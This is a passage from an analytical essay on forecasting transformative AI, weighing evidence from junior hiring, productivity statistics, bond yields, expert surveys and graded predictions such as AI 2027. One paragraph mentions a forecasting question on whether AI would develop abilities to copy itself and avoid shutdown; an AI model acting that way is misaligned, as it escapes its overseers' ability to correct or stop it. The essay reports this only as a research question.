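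AI cannot have started a decline that began before companies were using it. But the shift to remote work happened long before the gap in the ADP data grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, so it does not easily explain that increase unless its effects build up very slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find slower growth in AI-exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and advertisements, and their series ends in 2025.

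The two causes may also reinforce each other. Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which then became easy to automate.

### Government records and the missing spike

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, finds a similar pattern in American administrative records. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. This strengthens the evidence because the records are not limited to ADP's customers. But hiring fell immediately, which makes AI a less likely cause, since few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Some may still have delayed hiring while they waited to see what it could do.

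Exposure measures only what AI could do in an occupation. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied what happens when people use it. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, programming and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the tools appeared.

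Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has declined in Denmark, as it has in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors.

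The comparison would miss some indirect effects. For example, if firms using AI took customers from their rivals, the rivals might be the ones to hire less. More importantly, the records stop in December 2024, before coding agents became widespread. Humlum and Vestergaard published this version in March 2026, so even an excellent study of official records can be more than a year behind the technology.

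In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), an NPR report, Humlum cites newer data from Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs on more than 21,000 American firms. Entry-level headcount grew by 12% over two years at the firms that invested most in AI. This does not show that AI creates junior jobs, because growing firms have more money for both software and recruitment, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavy AI users are already replacing their junior staff.

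In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examine data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the American unemployment rate. They chose the summer because graduate unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that includes people who want a job but do not count as unemployed is nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not increase significantly either.

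This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the young people's losses, leaving their total employment only about 2% lower. The survey also has a small sample, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

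Fairlie and Wu do rule out the sudden jump that some business leaders had predicted for 2026. McCrory's forecast of no noticeable rise in unemployment by July 2027 is holding so far, while Amodei's could still come true by 2030.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. In an experiment within the survey, their willingness to use AI instead of a new recruit was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the work required judgement and knowledge of context. If they act on these answers, the effect should be visible in German hiring records for 2027 and 2028.

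### Years before productivity moves

Labour productivity is the value of what people produce per hour of work. It should rise if AI saves time and people use that time to produce more, whether or not anyone loses a job.

The official figures are noisy, however, so one good quarter proves very little. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, it had grown by only 1.9%, slightly less than the average since 1947.

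A rough calculation shows how long the wait could be. Suppose that productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a change is convincing once the average moves by twice its margin of uncertainty. If AI adds x points a year, the number of years needed is:

(2/x)²

If AI raised annual productivity growth by three percentage points, roughly what would happen if it made half of all work twice as fast over a decade, the increase would stand out in the first year. An increase of one point would take four years to detect, and half a point would take 16. The increase Acemoglu estimates, less than 0.07 points, would take more than 800 years. The annual figures would therefore quickly show the kind of growth the believers predict, but researchers can't use them to distinguish a small effect from none.

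A large effect could also start late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train people, redesign its processes and clean up its data. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly do not count the result as output, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later, tracing a J.

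Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a day. If ten of them spend a year reorganising the firm around AI, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. When they return to their normal jobs, everyone is 15% more productive and output reaches 115. Measured productivity has then risen 28% from its low point, which overstates the improvement because the earlier drop understated it. If firms employing a fifth of all workers did this in the same year, national productivity would first fall by 2% and end up 3% above its starting level.

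Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the early part of the curve in Denmark. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% of users at other workplaces. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work. But the study's financial data on firms end in 2022, so it cannot show whether the extra work produced anything valuable.

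People can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing productivity figure if nobody says when the upturn should come. If the problem is only a lag, firms that reorganised in 2023 and 2024 should pull ahead of similar firms that started later, and their spending on training and redesign should fall as their output per hour rises. If AI's effect is small, the early adopters will finish reorganising and be about as productive as the other firms. Comparing the two groups could settle the question years before the national average does. This requires company accounts linked to records of when each firm adopted AI, and a record that a firm bought a subscription is not enough.

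A rise in national output per hour would not by itself show that using AI had made workers more productive. Data centres, power plants and chips also raise output per hour, as does an economic recovery in which firms get more from their existing staff.

### What lenders would charge before a boom

Unlike jobs and productivity statistics, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth or a catastrophe, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high.

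The reasoning starts with saving. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow. If many people think this way, borrowers compete for scarce savings and interest rates rise. A simple version of the standard rule is:

real interest rate = impatience + growth

Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting at all. With impatience at 1% and expected growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the interest rate rises to 11%.

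Fear of catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. If people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rule would add five percentage points, raising the ordinary 3% rate to 8%. Interest rates are therefore a better indicator of these expectations than share prices, which might rise in a boom but would collapse in a catastrophe.

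Rates are far below 11%. In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid about 2% above inflation, and 30-year bonds paid about 2.5%. The ten-year rate was below zero in 2021, but most of the increase since then came in 2022, as central banks fought inflation and before ChatGPT appeared.

These rates are good evidence that investors as a group did not confidently expect a boom. They say much less about whether investors thought one possible. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years, and then either continues at 2% or jumps to 10% for the next 20. The same rule gives these real rates on a 30-year bond:

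| Chance of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of a boom barely changes interest rates, because a bond's payout is worth most to its owner if the boom never comes, and buyers price it mainly for that case. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a difference of 0.3 points. The actual 30-year rate was below even the 3% that the rule gives without a boom, so the rule is a poor guide to exact levels. A rise of several points without another obvious cause would be stronger evidence that investors expect a boom.

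In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for such movements in American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, whether extinction or a world of plenty, were less likely. If each release had convinced investors that a boom was coming, yields would have been expected to rise. But prices respond to surprises, so a good model that fell short of expectations could also lower yields. The sample is also small and predates the models behind most of AI's recent revenue.

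Believers can reply that investors are wrong. Bond traders have no special knowledge of AI research, and markets were slow to react to Covid-19 in early 2020. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that the market could be wrong, but point out that anyone who is sure of it could profit by betting now that bond prices will fall. That person could collect when other investors change their minds, without waiting for superintelligence.

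Such a bet can lose money for years before it pays off, and few funds have clients who would wait that long. An investor who expects human extinction also gains little from winning the bet, unless the money comes early enough to spend.

Ordinary people could act on the belief by borrowing. At a real rate of 2.5%, someone who borrows $100,000 for 30 years and repays it all at the end owes about $210,000 in today's money. In the boom above, average incomes would be about eight times as high by then, so the debt would be easy to repay. But banks lend against current salaries, and someone who expects to lose their job to AI has good reason to save instead. If enough people did so, belief in powerful AI could lower interest rates.

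## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Surveys collect forecasts from people who have thought hard about AI, unlike many of the investors whose views are reflected in bond prices. These forecasts range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from differences in the milestones the surveys cover.

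### What each date refers to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026, made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions on two other milestones, and the dates below come from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts.

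Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast the year ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecast dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

| Who answered | What AI has to do | Even chance by |
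|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test and a maths exam, solve language puzzles and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
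| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a longer Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI Digest, survey respondents | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
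| AI Futures Project | Replace all the human researchers at an AI company | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The two AI Impacts dates show how much wording matters. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The AI Digest's respondents used the same definition as the AI Impacts researchers but gave a date 17 years earlier, a difference that comes from who answered and when.

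The panel's forecast is also later than its median date of 2050 suggests, because that date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that a median implies gives, roughly, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. To count, the system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A single profession in which people still did better would be enough to delay the date.

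Definitions explain less of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The project also forecasts an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, which is close to the panel's milestone. Its members see a 35–65% chance of such an AI before 2028, while the median expert on the panel sees roughly a 20% chance of the panel's milestone by 2039. The two groups disagree about the speed of progress, although the panel answered six months before METR's report and might give earlier dates today.

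### Why one report moved the dates

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave three median forecasts for the arrival of the automated coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

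Replacing all human researchers is harder than replacing programmers. Lifland's median forecast for when AI would do it was about 2030, according to Zvi, but by November it was 2027. The team had calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%, so the forecasters who expected superintelligence soon had also underestimated progress on this question.

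Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress is a large effect. Part of the progress comes from more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour would have to grow by the square of that speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Cotra puts the factor needed today at about ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner.

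That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report. Sceptics could also use it to challenge METR's conclusion. If the true gain were only twofold, as the more cautious surveys of technical workers suggest, then by Cotra's reasoning AI could not be responsible for most of a doubling.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the new data in several ways, and most results fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these results adds little confidence, because nearly all the methods use data from Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself wants far more concrete evidence. Zvi thinks the researcher milestone is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

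### When sceptical forecasters were too slow

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. One question was whether AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and domain experts at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), but AI achieved such a score in July 2025.

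A single miss at 2.3% could be chance, since such events happen about once in 43 cases and the tournament had 172 questions, but later misses point in the same direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 6% for the first year. By September 2026 AI had produced a computer-checked proof that appeared to settle one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Williams reports that others have since verified it independently.

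The panel also forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In METR's newest measurement, the longest task that AI completes with 50% reliability is about a working week long. If the figure for 80% reliability is still a quarter of that, it is already around ten hours.

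The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a disagreement about how long AI would take to match superforecasters at forecasting. The statistician Nate Silver predicted 10–15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to calling superforecasters' views on this question "bullish".

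About a year after the institute described the disagreement, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, so Cowen seems to have been right. AI is still probably worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has held so far, but only because "meaningfully" allows for a small AI lead.

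### When believers were too fast

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's own merged code in May 2026. "Essentially all" was therefore too early even at Anthropic, and most employers are surely further behind. But Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected little change was further off than Amodei.

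In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This partly happened in programming, where Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. Few people regularly used general-purpose agents for shopping and office chores in 2025.

*2025 in AI predictions* collects bolder claims. It grades Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, but none did. A different AI system apparently solved one about nine months after his deadline. The expert panel had given the same 60% chance to AI solving one by a date 14 years away.

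The AI Digest survey is a fairer test because hundreds of people answered the same questions. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the respondents were mostly people who believed superintelligence was near.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
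| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They did well on the benchmarks, though those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The score they overestimated, on SWE-bench Verified, may be low partly because the benchmark is faulty. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%, less than the median forecast.

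The revenue result suggests that believers do not always exaggerate AI's practical effects, since they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one they would probably have predicted no more than about $19 billion. They did overestimate how much the public would worry about AI.

### Grading AI 2027

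The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario against events up to early 2026. On the measures it could quantify, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The result depends on how the predictions are weighted, since the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important.

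OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. The SWE-bench Verified score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up research, which increased at 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the team said this was mostly because they had started from too high an estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, made before METR's trial found that it slowed programmers down.

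In July the project raised its overall estimate to "more like 75%", and in August to 70–90%. By November the individual measures had spread much further apart:

- Anthropic's run rate of about $80 billion in October was well above the $55 billion that the scenario gave its leading company for 2026.
- A version of the scenario's timelines model predicted 80% success on tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Ten hours is a twelfth of that, or about 13 months behind if horizons double every 3.6 months.
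- The speed-up of research due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right.

A single percentage hides these differences. The last measure matters most to the forecast of superintelligence and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

According to a later note in *AI 2027*, 2027 was the writers' most likely single year, not their median. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, still far earlier than pragmatists expect.

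### Scoring the joint forecasts

The forecasts that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen made with Narayanan and Kapoor in November 2025 are harder to score because most are hedged.

| Joint forecast | Deadline | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match experts on all the main benchmarks of 2025 | End of 2028 | On track |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | End of 2029 | Open |
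| Strong AGI will probably not exist | Early 2029 | Open, but the AI Futures Project may no longer agree |
| People will still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Holding |
| AI will probably not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Already doubtful in mathematics |

The benchmark forecast looks accurate. According to Asterisk, the group extended it even to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions, and 99.9% when the model could use OpenAI's memory-management features.

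The forecast about simple tasks can hardly be proven wrong, because the group said only that unreliable AI would not surprise them much. As a rough starting point, the best system at the end of 2025 still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld, down from three quarters a year earlier.

The forecast about discovery may already have failed, depending on how one reads the word "independently". A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so on a strict reading the forecast could still stand. But the group expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, and few people in 2025 would have thought it normal for AI to solve famous open problems within a year. Both camps made this forecast, so the miss does not favour either. It also concerns mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so it is weak evidence about laboratory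 science.

The agreement that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only barely shared, has also weakened. Anyone in the AI Futures Project who now gives a 65% chance that AI will outperform experts before 2028 can no longer agree, unless they expect governments or companies to delay strong AGI.

### From test scores to the economy

A good record on test scores is a reason to trust a forecaster's next prediction about test scores. It is weaker support for a prediction about jobs, which also depends on what employers do. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 90% chance that AI will be capable of most entry-level office work by 2030. They give a 50% chance that companies will then adopt it quickly, and another 50% that those companies will cut staff instead of expanding. The chance of large job losses is:

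0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%

Becoming certain about the capability would raise the chance of large job losses only to 25%. But someone who had given the capability a 10% chance would have put large job losses at 2.5%, and moving from 10% to 90% would make them nine times as likely. The believers' record should therefore change the minds of people who doubted that AI would improve, but it is much weaker evidence against people who doubt that companies will move quickly. Believers can answer that the factors are not independent, since AI that is capable enough might make itself easier to adopt.

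Kokotajlo's record fits this division. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten describes as remarkably accurate. But AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. Many people published predictions in 2021, and he is famous partly because his turned out well, while hardly anyone remembers the bad ones.

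Naam, a sharp critic of those who believe superintelligence is imminent, calls some of their past forecasts "stunningly accurate" but thinks they greatly overestimate how long AI can work reliably on real research.

The superforecasters' failures do not count against the pragmatists, who are a different group. Superforecasters are selected for their past accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions, and share no theory of how technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor, who took no part in the 2.3% forecast, do have such a theory, and it is consistent with rapid progress on benchmarks.

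Superforecasters are no longer especially sceptical. Their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. They also give a 31.5% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture, in which case it would be hard to call AI a normal technology.

Pragmatists and other sceptics also need a record of forecasts, and a few have made predictions that can be checked. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. If METR is right that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, that prediction looks doubtful with a year to go.

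## Observations that would favour one side

A correct forecast is evidence for one camp only if the other camp expected something different. If AI matches human experts on another benchmark, for example, nobody has much reason to switch sides, because both camps thought this might happen soon.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right. Someone who gives the believers a 20% chance of being right has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If they then see something three times as probable on the believers' view, they multiply the odds by three and convert the result back into a probability:

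0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75/(1 + 0.75) = 43%

If the next piece of evidence is half as probable on the believers' view as on the other view, the odds fall to 0.375 and the probability to 27%. This calculation treats the two views as the only possibilities. Someone who also takes a narrow acceleration seriously, with AI improving quickly at programming and slowly at everything else, would have to give it its own probability.

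Two careful people can read the same METR report, agree on how strong its evidence is and still disagree about superintelligence, because they started from different probabilities. Williams starts from a low probability because "crazy things rarely happen". Evidence with a likelihood ratio of three would move a person from 2% to only about 6%. To reach 90%, someone who starts at 20% needs evidence with a combined ratio of 36, and someone who starts at 2% needs a ratio of 441.

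### Two searches for a deciding test

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Larsen, Kapoor and others spent about two days there looking for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed. According to the joint essay in Asterisk, they were "all quite surprised when the effort failed".

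*When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to assumptions that let each camp explain away unwelcome results. For example, AI models in 2025 were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear. OSWorld scores rose sharply during 2025, so the second explanation fits the evidence better so far.

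Evidence that seems to favour the believers can also fit both views. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, believers expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. A sceptic can reply that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so the labs will only reach the next obstacle sooner.

Participants also described several ways automated research might develop. Improvements could build on each other until progress explodes, or each could yield too little to keep the process going, as when r is below 1. Work that AI cannot do might limit overall progress, as in the bottleneck formula. Or automating some tasks might reveal new kinds of work that only people can do, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie". These all look alike at first, because in each case AI does more of the research and the research speeds up. Human researchers' daily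 work may be more revealing. If they keep taking on new kinds of work, the pie is expanding, and if they have less and less to do, the believers are probably right.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes an eight-week collaboration in the spring of 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They tried to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

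The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but they hardly converged. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions did not account for all of the worried group's change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

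One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants was 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would bring them only about 1.2 points closer on average, or 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities did not seem to be strong tests either.

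These numbers are small partly because the sceptics started with low probabilities. In the institute's example, a sceptic at 1% would move to about 3.4% after a particular result. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would move someone who started at 20% to 46%.

The study is also only indirect evidence about the debate over timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, with median dates of 2045 and 2450 for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future. A test in 2030 can't settle much of that disagreement. Forecasts about office work and AI research have much earlier deadlines, so evidence from the next few years should reduce the disagreement between believers and pragmatists more.

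At the end of the Asterisk essay, its writers said they were working together on metrics that would distinguish their two futures in advance, and told readers to "stay tuned". A year later, they do not seem to have published any.

The closest project, CRUX, does not include the AI 2027 team. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced it in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* as a group of 17 researchers who test AI agents on real-world tasks. In the first test, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to fix one. The test shows that an agent can do this task, but one attempt is too few to estimate how often it would fail. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate what AI does in practice, because they favour tasks that a computer can grade, but can also understate it, because they give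 the AI little time and money.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also say they want their agent leaderboard, HAL, to serve as an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They expect other barriers to remain even then. This could become a good test of the two sides' predictions. If agents reach the threshold in insurance, for example, change among insurers within a year or two would favour the believers, while little change for a decade would favour the pragmatists.

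### A transformed lab in an ordinary economy

In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra worried that AI's effects on the world might be "back-loaded". AI companies might use their systems mostly to improve AI and put little effort into products such as personal assistants, because those would be much easier to build later. Offices, shops and hospitals could then look normal until shortly before AI transformed the world.

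Slow adoption is therefore only weak evidence against the believers. Suppose it has a 95% chance of continuing through 2027 if the pragmatists are right, and a 70% chance if the believers are. Seeing slow adoption continue would then lower someone's confidence in the believers only from 20% to 16%.

The pragmatists' view is similarly hard to disprove. Narayanan told Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". If a lab doubles its pace of progress, this counts against his view of self-improvement but hardly against his view of adoption. Suppose such a doubling had a 90% chance if the believers are right and a 50% chance if the pragmatists are. Someone with 20% confidence in the believers would then move to 31% after seeing one. If they thought the pragmatists' arguments about bottlenecks implied a lower chance of a doubling,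 say 30%, they would move to 43%. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence of this kind.

Slow adoption becomes much stronger evidence against imminent superintelligence once AI has taken over AI research. Suppose AI replaces all the human researchers at a leading AI company in 2027, which the AI Futures Project considers plausible. If the economy still looks ordinary in 2032, people who predicted imminent superintelligence will have a hard time explaining why. But as long as AI hasn't replaced the researchers, they can keep postponing their later predictions, so some tests need a fixed deadline.

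Toner and colleagues identify two things that would affect the delay between automated research and wider effects. One is sample efficiency, or how few examples a system needs to learn a new task. An agent that could learn to settle claims from 20 old files could spread through the insurance industry quickly, while one that needed thousands of files from each insurer would take much longer. The other is how much trial and error the work requires. A drug researcher, however clever, often has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next. Simulations and automated laboratories could shorten the wait in some fields, but nobody knows how many.

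### Ten observations to watch

The workshop listed many indicators but set no thresholds, so the thresholds and dates below are judgements. Each row describes a result that one camp could explain much more easily than the other. The ECI rows refer to the best publicly tested model, and the insurance rows refer to claims above $10,000 at large insurers.

| Measure | Threshold | Date | Favours | What could fake it |
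|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI gain, with training compute growing no faster than before | 30 points in 2027 and more in 2028 | End of 2028 | Believers | Training on test-like problems, or much higher spending on agents and experiments |
| ECI gain after AI takes over a leading lab's research | 14 points a year or less | Two years after the takeover | Pragmatists | Deliberate pauses, or models kept secret |
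| Length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time | Nine hours or more | End of 2028 | Believers | Staff choosing easy tasks, or companies grading themselves generously |
| The same task length | Two hours or less | End of 2028 | Pragmatists | Staff handing over harder tasks as agents improve |
| Learning a new job from few examples | An agent trained mainly in simulation interviews legal clients and drafts complaints as well as lawyers do | End of 2028 | Believers | Similar cases in the training data |
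| Insurance claims that agents settle with no human review | A quarter | End of 2029 | Believers | Insurers choosing only simple claims |
| The same share, after trials show that agents are reliable enough | Less than 5% | Three years after the trials | Pragmatists | Trials that were easier than real claims |
| Software releases with regular users, per developer | Three times the level before AI | End of 2028 | Believers | Splitting one release into several |
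| US output per hour | 5% growth a year, two years running | End of 2030 | Believers | Data centre construction, or recovery from a recession |
| US output per hour, after agents can reliably do a day's office work | Average growth below 3% | Five years later | Pragmatists | Reorganisation that lowers measured output at first |

The length of real research tasks that AI agents can complete is probably the most useful measure over the next two years, because few other observations could change people's views as much in both directions. Naam's estimate for OpenAI is 16 minutes, so reaching nine hours by the end of 2028 would require a doubling about every five months. Suppose the chance of this is 60% if the believers are right and 10% if the pragmatists are. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the believers are right would then raise that to 60% if agents reach nine hours, and lower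 it to 10% if they do not.

The computing condition in the ECI rows matters because a company can speed up progress by buying more chips for as long as its money lasts. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A gain of 30 points in one year could be a single jump, like the one some people see in Claude Mythos Preview, so the threshold also requires a larger gain the following year.

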